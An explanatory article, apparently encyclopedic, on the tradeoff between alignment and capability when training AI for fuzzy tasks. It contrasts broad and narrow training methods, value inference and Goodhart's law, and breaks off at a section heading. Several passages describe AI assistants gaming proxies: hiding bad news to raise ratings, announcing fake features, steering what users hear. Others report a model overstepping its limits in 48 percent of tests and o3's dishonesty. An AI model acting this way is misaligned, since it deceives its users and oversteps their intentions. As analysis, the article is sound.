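# The tradeoff between alignment and capability in training AI for tasks that are hard to specify

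## The personal-assistant problem and the argument built on it

In AI safety, the tradeoff between alignment and capability is the claim that the training methods best able to make an AI system outperform people are also the most likely to leave it pursuing something its users did not want. The claim concerns tasks that nobody can specify exactly. A developer can train the system on a measurable proxy for the goal and let it find its own way there, which gives up some alignment, or keep it close to what a sensible person would do at each step, which gives up some capability.

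Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, described the problem in 2018 while summarizing a training scheme by Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI. She imagines training a system, the *learner*, to be a good personal assistant. The learner is capable enough that it would become far better at the job than any human if it were trained to maximize a perfect "personal assistant" objective. The only obstacle is that nobody knows how to write that objective.

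Suppose the founder of a small company asks such an assistant to arrange her next three months so that the product launch goes well. The assistant will have to answer mail, move meetings, chase suppliers and decide which of her other commitments can slip. She would recognize many bad outcomes if she saw them, but she could not list the conditions for a good three months. Even afterwards, she would find some outcomes hard to judge, such as the product selling out and two engineers quitting.

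Commercial systems already do parts of this work. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of the model, lists filling in web forms, updating customer records and organizing a calendar among the tedious jobs the model can take over. These jobs have an end state that a user can inspect, which is mostly not true of arranging a quarter well.

### Learners, rewards and proxies

In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) describe the setting as a series of steps. At each step the learner takes an action, such as sending an email, and receives an observation, such as the reply. Training changes the learner's *policy*, which assigns a probability to each possible next action given everything that has happened so far.

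In *reinforcement learning* the learner also receives a reward at each step, a single number, and training pushes the policy toward actions that bring more reward over time. A common target is the discounted sum

$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With one step per day and $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward on a launch day ninety days away counts for about 40 percent of the same reward today. Even this setting amounts to a judgment about what the founder wants, and she has probably never thought about it.

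*Imitation learning* needs no reward of that kind. It uses records of how a skilled person acted to train a policy that resembles that person's. If good human assistants phone the printer before they approve a brochure, the AI learns to do the same.

A reward has to come from something measurable. The *true objective* is what the founder wants, and a *proxy* is the signal that training uses in its place. For the launch, the proxy might be first-week sales, the number of days without a clash in her calendar, or a rating that she gives the assistant every Friday. Each usually rises when things go well, but can also rise when they don't. Deep discounts lift first-week sales at a loss, and an assistant can lift its Friday rating by holding bad news until Monday. Leike and colleagues point to the same gap in ordinary machine learning, where researchers score translations with a formula called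 BLEU and generated pictures with similar automatic measures. These formulas track quality loosely, and a system that directly optimizes one of them produces degenerate output.

One more quantity is useful, a measure of how far a policy has moved from human behavior. Researchers commonly use the *KL divergence* (after Kullback and Leibler). For a learner's policy $\pi$ and a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ in a given situation, it is

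$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_a \pi(a) \ln \frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)},$$

summed over the possible actions $a$. Say a supplier has gone quiet. Human assistants phone half the time and wait a day the other half, while the learner phones nine times in ten. The divergence is $0.9 \ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 \ln(0.1/0.5)$, or about 0.37. Had the learner behaved just as the humans do, it would be 0. Now suppose that the learner always cancels the order and buys from a rival, which human assistants do once in a thousand such cases. The divergence jumps to $\ln 1000$, about 6.9, and if no human ever did it, the divergence would be infinite. The number measures how unusual the behavior is and nothing else. Cancelling the order might be a blunder or the move that saves the launch, and the divergence is 6.9 either way.

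### Fuzzy tasks, and what "superhuman" means for them

The founder's request is a *fuzzy* task. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, places tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. At the crisp end, people can verify success and experts reliably agree on the right answer, as with a mathematical proof. At the fuzzy end, it is hard to specify what makes an output good, and reasonable experts may disagree. *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (Cotra, 2021) instead calls a task fuzzy if no simple signal that a programmer could hard-code is adequate for teaching it. The two definitions mostly pick out the same tasks, but they differ on recognizing objects in photographs. Bowkis and colleagues count this as fuzzy because nobody can state the rule for what looks like a bus. Cotra would hardly count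 it as a central case, because large sets of labeled pictures already show a learner what people want.

People cannot say how they recognize a bus, but they recognize one correctly, so it is easy to supervise a learner on that task. Bowkis and colleagues reserve the phrase *hard to supervise* for fuzzy tasks on which human judgment is systematically flawed. A three-month launch plan contains tasks of both sorts. The founder can easily tell that an email to an investor is rude. It is harder for her to judge whether she should have launched in May instead of March, because she lives through only one of the two versions and is likely to favor the plan she already had. In the talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike says that in training, the ground truth exists somewhere but trainers usually cannot access it, so they build proxies for it. For now they can pay people to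 supply the answers, but he expects this to stop working eventually.

"Superhuman" has a clear meaning when a task is precisely specified. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, is better at Go than any human, and Cotra thinks it probably makes moves that top players could not reliably recognize as good. Nobody needed to recognize them, because the rules of Go determine who won, and that signal was enough to draw out the program's full playing strength.

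Calling a model "superhuman" at a fuzzy task requires a comparison group and a distinction between what the model could do and what anyone can get it to do. Cotra uses the word for models that beat some large and relevant group of people. Her example is GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which she thought could give better health advice than strangers on Reddit or Facebook. It did not do so reliably, because when asked about an illness it tended to continue the text as a random internet user might. This gap between potential and actual performance is a small-scale version of the personal-assistant problem.

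The other addition is the way in which the system is better than people. It might be faster, reading every supplier contract overnight. It might be broader, combining the knowledge of a lawyer, a logistics planner and a travel agent. Or it might follow a *novel policy*, one that no human follows and that people may be unable to judge in advance. Leike and colleagues illustrate this last possibility with Move 37, a move by an earlier DeepMind program, AlphaGo, that no human would have recommended and that turned the game in its favor. They compare it with an unwelcome surprise that a human observer would also have failed to predict, a program exploiting a bug in its simulator. In Go, people can soon judge a surprising move by the result of the game, but a founder whose assistant proposes to cancel the launch event and spend the money on packaging has no comparable result to check.

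Common tests do not cover this case. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can Already Do Some Work Tasks* describes GDPval, an OpenAI test of professional work in which professionals compare AI-made and human-made work from their own field without knowing which is which. Such a test can identify work that experts recognize as better than their own. It will tend to miss work that is better in ways they do not recognize, and it may reward work that only looks better.

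It is unclear how far current systems have come in this last sense. In *Alignment is not solved*, published in January 2026, Leike wrote that models "aren't really superhuman yet", since people could still read and understand their outputs, and that Anthropic had made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks despite spending much of 2025 on them. Bowkis and colleagues also reported minimal progress in May, but they cite Leike for it, so their report adds little independent evidence. Stronger models have appeared since.

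### Trying to help and managing to

Christiano calls an AI system "aligned" if it is trying to do what its user wants it to do. He gave this definition, under the fuller name *intent alignment*, in a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan for the podcast AXRP. The definition concerns the system's aims, not its skill. Suppose the assistant concludes that the founder likes large events and books a hall for six hundred, when she would have preferred a dinner for twenty. The assistant was wrong about her tastes, but it was aligned in Christiano's sense because it was trying to do what she wanted. Better information about her would make it better at its job without making it more aligned.

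The opposite case is an assistant that is competent but misaligned. It fills the hall very well because training rewarded attendance, and it would keep filling halls after learning that she hates them. Developers have begun to test for something like this separately from skill. OpenAI describes an evaluation that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether the model oversteps the limits on what it may do. The company reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model running without its production safeguards, went beyond the permitted target in 48 percent of cases, and that GPT-6 Astra did so in none.

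Leike and colleagues draw the boundary differently. They define a solution to the alignment problem as a policy whose *behavior* accords with the user's intentions, and on a strict reading the hall for six hundred fails that standard. The choice of definition affects whether we can state the tradeoff. If "aligned" meant "does what the user wanted", a clumsy assistant would fall short on alignment as well as ability, and it would make little sense to ask how much of one to give up for the other. Christiano's definition avoids this problem by separating alignment from ability.

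The definition's weak point is the word "trying", which has no precise meaning for a neural network; Christiano himself has called the definition imprecise. A learner that infers the founder's wishes from her past behavior and gets them badly wrong could be described as trying to help but mistaken, or as pursuing something else altogether, and the definition gives no way to choose between these descriptions. The difference matters less to the founder as the learner becomes more capable, because a skilled assistant that badly misunderstands her wishes can do as much damage as one that never aimed at them.

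### The four premises

With these terms, Cotra's reasoning comes to four premises and a conclusion.

1. Nobody can fully specify the true objective of a complex fuzzy task.
2. Strong optimization of an imperfect proxy can end badly, even if the proxy is almost right.
3. Keeping the learner close to human judgment lowers that risk.
4. Keeping the learner close to human judgment limits what it can achieve.

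Therefore, with these methods, more capability costs some alignment, and more assurance of alignment costs some capability.

The methods range from *broad* to *narrow*. Broad methods score long-run outcomes or infer a person's deep values, and let the learner choose the means. Narrow methods train the learner to do what a person would do, or would judge reasonable, at each step.

Leike and colleagues support the claim about specification when they say that users have only an implicit understanding of the objective. They also suggest a way around this. People learn one another's intentions without a formal definition, and machine learning is good at learning fuzzy concepts from examples, so a second model could learn from the user's feedback what to reward. They assume that such a model can learn the user's intentions "to a sufficiently high accuracy". Their proposal weakens the first premise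 but doesn't remove it. A reward learned from a few thousand of the founder's judgments is still a proxy, with errors wherever her judgments were sparse or mistaken. How much accuracy is sufficient depends on how strongly the learner optimizes for that reward.

The second premise is about this, and its important word is "strong". Told to maximize first-week sales, a weak assistant sends more promotional emails. A much stronger one might discover that sales also rise if it announces features that do not exist and keeps the founder away from the engineers who would object. Both assistants pursue the same proxy, but the stronger one is better at finding ways to raise it. Cotra recounts a 2020 experiment that provides small-scale evidence for this pattern. Stiennon and colleagues trained a language model to summarize Reddit posts, using a reward model that had learned from human ratings. When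 they optimized against the reward model too hard, the summaries became repetitive and even offensive. A penalty for drifting too far from human-written summaries dealt with the problem. The experiment supports the second and third premises together, but only in a mild form, since the failures were bad summaries that anyone could spot. People disagree about whether the same mechanism leads to disaster when the learner is powerful and its failures are hard to see.

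Cotra claims only that staying close to human judgment reduces the risk considerably. It does not make a system safe, since human assistants forget things and a few of them steal. The argument requires only that known human behavior include far fewer catastrophes than the full range of what a capable optimizer might try. Even this is open to doubt, because a quarter's work consists of thousands of small decisions. Each might look like something a person would do, even though together they form a plan that no person would have made.

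The best support for the fourth premise is a remark by Leike and colleagues about feedback methods, such as demonstrations, that require the user to know roughly what the best behavior is. They write that following the behavior such a user induces "typically does not lead to strongly superhuman performance". But the premise concerns novel policies and does little to rule out superhuman speed or breadth, since a faithful copy of an ordinary assistant could still work around the clock in a thousand places at once. Human judgment is also a looser limit than human behavior. Leike and colleagues assume that for many tasks it is easier to evaluate an outcome than to produce it, and a founder who could never have devised a particular launch plan may well see that it is a good one. Her judgment then limits the assistant to what she can recognize as good, which may be well above what she can do herself.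 This gap is smaller on hard-to-supervise tasks because, as Bowkis and colleagues argue, human approval is not a reliable sign that the work on them is correct.

Christiano illustrates the resulting choice with an AI that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and supports it with a physics argument nobody can follow. The people in charge can approve the design and see what happens, or reject it because they do not understand it. If they always reject such proposals, they permanently give up many things the AI could have done for them. The founder faces the same choice when her assistant recommends, for reasons she cannot understand, that she launch in a different country.

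The premises describe the methods on Cotra's spectrum and do not prove that every possible training method faces this tradeoff. Cotra adds that the same tension appears inside a single method whenever its designer decides how much freedom to allow. The tradeoff matters little for a weak learner, which never comes near the limit that human judgment imposes, but it matters for the learner in the thought experiment, which could surpass everyone if it had the right objective. Cotra asks how anyone could build such a learner to be both aligned and far more capable than the best humans if people can align only systems that closely replicate human behavior. Christiano's proposed answer, *amplification*, keeps each learner close to its overseer and tries to make the overseer more capable by giving a person many copies of the AI to work with.

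## Training methods from broad to narrow

Cotra lists five ways to train the founder's assistant, two broad and three narrow. Four of them are the broad and narrow forms of reinforcement learning and *inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL). Ordinary reinforcement learning searches for behavior that earns a given reward. In IRL, the learner infers a reward that would explain recorded behavior, then acts to earn that reward.

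### The five methods

In *broad reinforcement learning*, the assistant acts in the world, and people occasionally reward it according to how satisfied they are with the eventual consequences. The founder might enter one score from 0 to 10 at the end of the quarter. Training raises the expected discounted sum of rewards, nearly all of which are zero. The rewards depend on the results, not on how the assistant achieved them. If the assistant moves the launch to another city, drops the supplier and sells through a channel that nobody in the industry uses, and the score is high, training makes that whole course of action more likely. A single score for three months of decisions also does not show which decisions earned it, which researchers call the *credit assignment* problem. Leike and colleagues see an advantage in leaving this problem to the learner, because the founder can then score a quarter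 without knowing which decisions made it go well.

*Broad inverse reinforcement learning* learns from the founder's own actions, such as her mail, her purchases and the meetings she cancels, rather than from scores. The learner infers her deep long-term values, perhaps using a detailed model of human psychology to separate what she wants from the mistakes she makes in pursuing it. It then does whatever serves those values best. It treats her habits only as evidence of her values, so it may depart from all of them. If it infers that she founded the company to have more time with her children, it may scale back the launch or look for a buyer for the business.

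*Narrow reinforcement learning* also adds up rewards, but people give them often, and for the choices themselves. Cotra points to TAMER, an earlier system in which a human trainer rewards actions directly. The founder approves when the assistant proposes to phone the printer, and marks it down when it proposes to tell the press about a feature that does not exist. The assistant can still earn a reward for a step she would never have thought of, but not for one whose merit she cannot see.

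*Narrow inverse reinforcement learning* infers people's near-term aims by assuming that their actions are roughly optimal for those aims. Records of the founder rearranging her calendar may show that she protects her mornings and never moves a meeting with an investor. The learner can then pursue both aims in a week unlike any in the records, without knowing why she wants her mornings free.

In its simplest form, *imitation learning* takes pairs of a situation $s_i$ and the action $a_i$ that a skilled human assistant took in it, and maximizes

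$$\sum_i \ln \pi(a_i \mid s_i),$$

the total log-probability that the policy gives to the recorded actions. In a variant that Cotra mentions, a second model tries to tell the learner's actions from the expert's, and the learner trains to fool it. A successful imitator chooses among the things the expert does, about as often as the expert does them. It would run the launch as a good human assistant would, ordinary slips included.

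Imitation and narrow IRL are nearly the same method for a perfect learner, but they differ when the learner lacks some of the expert's skills. Suppose a human assistant settles half of all billing disputes with a standard phone script and the other half with a carefully argued letter, which the learner cannot yet write. An imitator will attempt the letter half the time and send something garbled. A learner that has inferred that the aim is to end the dispute can use the script every time.

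The table adds one decision that all five would face during the quarter.

| Method | Data | Quantity optimized | What happens when a supplier goes quiet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad reinforcement learning | Occasional scores for how things turned out | Expected total of those scores | Whatever has led to high final scores, including a sudden switch to a rival |
| Broad IRL | Everything the founder does | Her inferred long-term values | Perhaps a smaller launch that needs no supplier |
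| Narrow reinforcement learning | Frequent ratings of single choices | Expected total of those ratings | The step she is likeliest to approve, such as an offer to pay for faster shipping |
| Narrow IRL | Records of people at work | Their inferred near-term aims | The quickest route to a firm delivery date that keeps the supplier friendly |
| Imitation learning | Records of an expert at work | Match with the expert's actions | A phone call half the time and a day's wait the other half, as human assistants do |

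### Two meanings of "narrow"

In Arbital's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, Christiano draws a similar contrast between ways of learning what a person wants. At the ambitious extreme, the AI learns her preferences over very long-term outcomes well enough to keep pursuing her goals if she died tomorrow. Over months or years, it may adopt subgoals radically different from hers. At the narrow extreme, it learns, for example, that she is trying to schedule an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone. It may correct what she would recognize as errors, but it doesn't change her short-term goals.

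Christiano thinks the ambitious version is very hard. People give inconsistent answers to simple questions about what they want, such as how to weigh their own welfare against other people's, and he doubts that a unified answer always exists. The learner would also have to extrapolate to questions most people have never considered, such as which creatures they should care about. The narrow version seems tractable to him, but he worries that it may not be enough, because a sufficiently clever machine could make much better long-term plans than people can, and people will eventually want those plans.

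He still expects narrow value learning to achieve more than it first seems to. Its users have clear instrumental goals, such as acquiring resources and staying in effective control of their AI systems. A learner could use all its ingenuity to pursue these goals, and the users could decide later what the resources are for. A learner that understood a person's short-term aims could also help her think by removing mistakes in reasoning that she would disown, without knowing what she will conclude. He also thinks people working with AI assistants may form very sophisticated plans, which is the idea behind amplification.

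The learner in the argument about resources is less narrow than it sounds. Its goals are familiar, but if it gathers resources with all its ingenuity, it may use methods that no person would use or could judge. Christiano concedes that it would need a robust grasp of concepts like "meaningful control". It would fall near the middle of Cotra's spectrum, because its goals are narrow but its methods are broad.

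Rohin Shah, who edited a series of essays on value learning for the AI Alignment Forum, uses "narrow" differently. For him, narrow value learning produces the behavior people want in a limited domain, and that behavior isn't expected to carry over to new circumstances. He uses the word as a matter of degree, so a system that learns which food someone likes is very narrow, while one that works out a person's life goals and helps her reach them is very general. His simplest case of narrow value learning is imitation. He also includes learning from people's preferences between behaviors, which he thinks can surpass human performance. When a reader asked whether he had meant to give Christiano's term a second meaning, Shah said he had, because he thought both definitions described the same thing.

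Shah's and Cotra's definitions of "narrow" often agree, but an assistant that controls only the advertising budget and is trained on year-end profit is narrow by Shah's definition and broad by Cotra's. The reverse can also happen, since an imitator that handles everything a human assistant handles is narrow by Cotra's definition but far more general by Shah's. Cotra's definition is the relevant one here because her tradeoff depends on how far the means may depart from human judgment. Restricting the domain reduces risk differently, by making fewer bad outcomes possible. Leike and colleagues compare choosing music for a user with cleaning a room, where a mistake can break things.

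### Why behavior does not settle what a person values

Broad IRL depends on telling a person's values from her mistakes. Christiano isolates this difficulty by assuming unlimited computing power and a complete table of what someone would do after any sequence of observations. The remaining task, which he calls the *easy goal inference problem*, is to find any reasonable approximation of what she wants. He considers it wide open. More data cannot help, because the table already contains all of it, and neither can a more accurate model of her, because a perfectly accurate one just copies her. To do better than she does, the learner needs an account of which parts of her behavior are errors, and Christiano considers producing that account the main part of the problem.

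Suppose the founder blocks out an hour for the gym every Tuesday and always works through it. After watching for a year, the assistant can predict this perfectly, but several explanations fit what it has seen, and they call for different actions. If she cares more about work than exercise and is acting sensibly, the assistant should delete the hour. If she cares more about exercise but gives in to whatever seems urgent, it should hold her mail until she is back. She might also care about neither and work through the hour from habit, or even, absurdly, hate working more than anything and reliably pick the option she likes least.

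Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, turn this into a theorem. They describe a person by a reward function $R$, which represents what she wants, and a *planner* $p$, which turns wants into behavior and contains all her biases. If her policy is $\pi$, a pair fits the evidence when

$$p(R) = \pi.$$

For every policy $\pi$ and every reward function $R$, some planner turns $R$ into $\pi$, since a planner can ignore $R$ and always output $\pi$. If the founder gets a reward of 1 for working and 0 for the gym, and her planner picks the option with the larger reward, she works. If working gets −1 instead and her planner picks the option with the smaller reward, she still works. An earlier theorem on corrupted rewards also implies a bound on the damage. Whatever policy the AI follows, there is a reward function on which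 it loses at least half as much as the worst possible policy could lose on any reward function. Since every reward function fits the person's behavior, observing that behavior cannot rule this one out.

Armstrong and Mindermann find that preferring the simplest explanation, which is how scientists usually resolve such puzzles, does not help here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and reward together. Any pair that fits must contain enough information to generate the policy, and a few extra lines of code can turn the policy into an absurd pair, such as the one whose planner ignores all rewards. The absurd pairs are therefore among the simplest. Reversing the signs of both planner and reward also adds almost no length, so simplicity cannot distinguish the founder's values from their opposite. These results assume a programming language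 in which such operations are short. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that any sensible account of a person is much longer than the absurd ones, because it would have to explain, for example, why irrelevant numbers sway what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the learner needs *normative assumptions*, beliefs about what people tend to want and what counts as roughly rational, which no amount of observation can supply. People must already share such assumptions, because they judge one another's wishes and lapses and often agree. How many a machine would need is disputed. In an online exchange with Armstrong, a reader objected that obvious assumptions would already rule out a lot. If someone picks up a knife and makes a sandwich when she could have stabbed herself, that is evidence that she doesn't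 always do what she likes least. Armstrong answered that any particular reward function is easy to reject, but a huge number of others remain, many of them simpler than the right one, and a list of examples long enough to exclude them all would amount to writing the right one by hand. Still, the theorem only rules out learning values from behavior alone. It doesn't show how much a machine could learn with a modest set of assumptions.

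One useful assumption, the most common in IRL, is that people are *noisily rational*, meaning that they choose each option with a probability proportional to the exponential of its value. If the founder worked during nine of every ten hours she had set aside for the gym, this model would put the value of working $\ln 9$, or about 2.2 units, above that of exercise. The estimate would be the same if she regretted every one of those hours, because the model treats errors as random and hers all go the same way. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, assume instead that a person plans a little way ahead, acts, and then plans again. Their system can infer a goal from actions that fail to reach it. This is progress on mistakes caused by shortsighted planning, but an assistant would need to recognize many other kinds.

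In a simple enough domain, a crude model of error is good enough. Christiano thinks the approach can work for driving but probably cannot for running a company, which is close to what the founder has asked for. This also explains why narrow IRL is the more cautious method. It too rests on a normative assumption, that people are roughly good at pursuing their near-term aims, but a mistake there does little harm. Narrow IRL would learn that Tuesday's gym hour is available for meetings, which would leave her no worse off, whereas broad IRL might reorganize her year around a misreading of what she wants.

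### The reward engineering problem

Christiano has also considered an easier setting, in which the overseer is smarter than the learner and makes good decisions. The learner acts for a while and produces a transcript, which the overseer turns into a reward between 0 and 1, using any tools she likes. She has to choose rewards that make good decisions the learner's best strategy. Following the researcher Daniel Dewey, Christiano calls this the *reward engineering problem*. He knows of three basic approaches, which correspond to methods on Cotra's list, and none of them works reliably even in this easier setting.

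Under *direct supervision*, the overseer scores the learner's behavior, and the learner is trained to maximize that score. Christiano imagines a learner that is asked to draw an original picture but alters an existing one. The learner needs only one picture to do this, but the overseer would have to compare the result with every existing picture to catch it. The founder would face the same problem if an assistant copied its slogan from a forgotten advertisement. The overseer's greater intelligence does not help much, because the learner has information about how it arrived at the action and she does not. She could also train the learner to explain its choices, but an honest explanation will sometimes lower its score, so the two training goals conflict.

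The second approach is imitation, but an overseer who is more skilled than the learner can be a bad example to copy. In Christiano's example, the overseer stacks blocks quickly, and her tower stands 99 times in 100. The learner is clumsier, and its tower falls every time it works at that speed. It ought to stack slowly, but the overseer never does, so the data contains no examples of slow stacking. The learner will probably copy her speed and fail, since the data does include some failures. A model used to distinguish original pictures from copied ones has the same difficulty detecting plagiarism as the overseer.

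Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) would let the learner infer that towers should stand, which is more useful than copying speed. But if the overseer always builds perfect towers, her demonstrations don't show which imperfections she would accept. A learner that can build a tall tower or a stable one, but not both, can't tell from them which she would prefer. The inferred reward function also replaces the overseer in judging behavior, and it can fail to detect the copied picture just as she did.

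In Cotra's thought experiment, the learner could become far better than any human, so a founder working alone would soon stop being smarter than the learner. Amplification tries to keep the overseer smarter by strengthening it as the learner improves. Even if this succeeds, the problems with the copied picture and the fast tower remain.

### What a developer can vary

"Broad" and "narrow" each describe a bundle of settings that a developer can change separately. One is the *time horizon*, the stretch of future rewards that count when training evaluates an action. Suppose the founder rates how well the launch stands on a scale from 0 to 100, and let $V(s)$ be her rating of state $s$. A natural reward for each step is the change in this rating. Over $T$ steps the changes add up to

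$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big[V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)\big] = V(s_T) - V(s_0),$$

because every rating in between cancels. She has been scoring single steps, yet a learner that counts the whole quarter optimizes only where the quarter ends up, which is a broad objective. A learner that counts one step at a time optimizes something much narrower. Say the launch stands at 50. Telling an investor about a delay lowers it to 40, and the investor then introduces a better supplier, which raises it to 70. Over the full horizon the two steps earn 20 points. With a horizon of one step, the honest conversation costs 10 points and the learner avoids it.

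Training an assistant to maximize reward over a long horizon creates another problem, even when people reward only reasonable actions. The assistant might let a dispute with the printer grow, because settling a bad dispute earns more approval than never having one. An assistant with a one-step horizon, which maximizes only the reward for its current action, gains nothing by letting the dispute grow.

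The kind of feedback is a separate choice from the length of the horizon, and it can make up for some of what a short horizon loses. David Lindner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, told AXRP (2025) that his group's method, MONA, trains an agent to maximize only its immediate reward. That reward includes a person's judgment of how promising the step is for the future. The founder can approve the conversation with the investor because she expects some good to come of it, but she would not approve a long-range scheme that she cannot follow.

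People can judge an action before its consequences are known or judge the consequences afterward. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) calls the first "human prejudgement" and contrasts it with *grounded* rewards, which are based on what happened. A person can still supply a grounded reward, so scoring outcomes doesn't require replacing human opinion with instruments. An expert who approves a cake recipe is prejudging it, while someone who eats the cake and reports how it tastes is supplying a grounded reward.

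Feedback can be *dense or sparse*, depending partly on how expensive it is to collect. Christiano observes in Arbital's *Reward engineering* that many of the objectives people care about depend on expensive human feedback, and that reinforcement learning will probably need complex proxies to replace it. A learned reward model is such a proxy. Once the founder has compared a few hundred drafts, the model can score millions that she never sees, so the learner receives dense feedback even though she gave very little.

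The last factor is the *strength of optimization*. Leike and colleagues list several ways to adjust an agent's performance, including the number of training steps, the size of the model and the amount of search before each move. They expect stronger agents to produce more surprising, unintended behavior, but also point out that a more competent agent may be better at avoiding unsafe situations. A weakly optimized broad objective can therefore be safer in practice than a narrow one that a powerful learner has had a long time to exploit.

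### Where current training methods fall

Developers of large language models combine several kinds of training, and each has its own typical settings.

| Training | Horizon | What it scores | Frequency of feedback | Pressure to raise a reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on human text | The next word or part of a word | Match with what somebody wrote | Every word | None |
| Fine-tuning on demonstrations | The next word or part of a word | Match with a chosen example | Every word | None |
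| Human or AI preferences | One answer or a short exchange | The answer, before anyone acts on it | Once per answer | Moderate, often with a penalty for drifting |
| Rubric rewards | One answer or one report | The answer, against written criteria | Once per answer, combined from many criteria | Moderate to strong |
| Problems with checkable answers | One attempt | The final result | Once per attempt | Strong |
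| Long-running agents | Hours to months | What happens in the world | Anything from one final score to constant measurement | Strong |

Pretraining and demonstrations both train a model to imitate people. In pretraining, it imitates everyone who wrote the text, which is why GPT-3 answered medical questions like a random internet user. Demonstrations then train it to imitate a few chosen people. Training on preferences comes close to narrow reinforcement learning, since raters judge an answer without waiting to see its effects. Replacing the human raters with an AI makes ratings cheaper but doesn't change the horizon or the target. Rubrics split a rater's overall impression into separate questions, such as whether a launch plan includes a budget, which a grading model usually answers.

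Training on checkable problems is the broadest method in wide use, and it works on clearly specified tasks. Silver and Sutton's main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for mathematics. It started with about a hundred thousand formal proofs from human mathematicians, then generated a hundred million more by trial and error, using a program to check them. It became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Coding models similarly learn from running their code. This training would also suit the office chores OpenAI lists for GPT-6 Astra.

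Silver and Sutton want to go much further in this direction. The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* reports that Sutton, a Turing Award winner, argued in a well-known 2019 essay that the biggest advances in AI have come from computing power and learning, much more than from human insight built into the machine. Silver, his former student, leads reinforcement learning at DeepMind. In their 2025 essay, they write that prejudgement usually puts an "impenetrable ceiling" on performance, because a learner cannot discover strategies that its raters fail to appreciate. They add that a system trained to reason like the experts of a thousand years ago might have explained physics in religious terms, and only experiments on the real world could have shown it to be wrong.

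"Welcome to the Era of Experience" describes the language models of the time as trained mostly on short exchanges, with little carried over from one to the next. It proposes agents that learn continuously for months or years. A health agent, for example, might follow someone's sleep and activity through a wearable device and adjust its advice based on the results. The user would state a goal such as "improve my fitness", and a neural network would turn it into a reward made of measurements like resting heart rate and hours of sleep. Her reports of how satisfied she is would correct the network when it chose the wrong measurements. For a founder launching a product, the measurements might be sales, refunds and how often she works past midnight.

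This is broad reinforcement learning with human correction added, and so far the evidence for it comes from tasks with clearly defined rewards. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier agents of this kind mastered Go and many video games but did not carry over to open-ended problems with ill-defined rewards. They expect the variety of real-world signals to overcome this limit, but they have not yet shown it on a task like the founder's quarter.

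The researcher Steven Byrnes replies in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. He agrees that future AI may look more like a game-playing agent than like today's language models, but he strongly disputes that anyone knows, even in outline, how to make such an agent follow human commands or care about human welfare. His concern is with these future systems. He thought the dishonesty of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025, reflected a minor problem in the training setup. He expected companies to correct it soon, since they can penalize flagrant lying just as they reward right answers. OpenAI's 48 percent figure for GPT-5.6 Sol measures overstepping limits rather than lying, but it suggests that companies have found such corrections harder than he expected. Silver and Sutton's correction relies on the user's reported satisfaction, and an assistant that learns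 over months has time to discover that it can raise that satisfaction by controlling what the user hears.

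## Why an almost-right objective can fail under strong optimization

The economist Charles Goodhart remarked in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once people rely on them for control. *Goodhart's law* is usually shortened to "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Cotra's second premise applies the law to a learner that optimizes a proxy, and adds that the result can be very bad even when the proxy is almost right. Whether that holds depends on what the proxy gets wrong, because some errors only waste effort while others do more harm the harder the learner searches.

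### Four ways for a proxy and a goal to come apart

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways that optimizing a proxy can fail. One, *regressional* failure, comes from noise in the proxy. Suppose a founder quickly rates twenty drafts of an announcement, and an AI assistant sends the one she rated highest. Her ratings depend partly on the draft and partly on her mood. The top-rated draft is probably a good one that she also read in a good mood, so it is a little worse than its rating suggests.

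*Extremal* failure happens when optimization pushes the proxy outside the range in which it correlates with the goal. The founder usually gets more done in weeks with fewer meetings, but in a week with none she would miss the call in which her supplier reports a fault. *Causal* failure happens when the proxy correlates with the goal but doesn't cause it. Her messages to the team are cheerful when the launch is going well, but an assistant that rewrites them in a cheerful tone does nothing to help the launch. *Adversarial* failure happens when someone exploits the proxy on purpose. A supplier that learns that the assistant picks vendors by their online reviews can buy reviews. The assistant can likewise exploit the founder's ratings if it works out what raises them.

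Regressional failure is the mildest of these, and a short calculation shows why. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, consider a proxy that equals the true reward plus independent noise. Suppose both follow normal distributions, with variance $\sigma_r^2$ for the reward and $\sigma_n^2$ for the noise. If an option's proxy score is $y$ points above average, its true reward can be expected to exceed the average by

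$$y \cdot \frac{\sigma_r^2}{\sigma_r^2 + \sigma_n^2}.$$

If draft quality and the effect of the founder's mood on her ratings vary equally, a draft she rates 4 points above average is really 2 points better, on average. The other 2 points are luck, but a higher rating always means a better draft in expectation. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this as the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat, since we can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much to discount the score. Such noise cannot make strong optimization worse than weak optimization, so a disaster must have another cause.

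### A proxy that leaves something out

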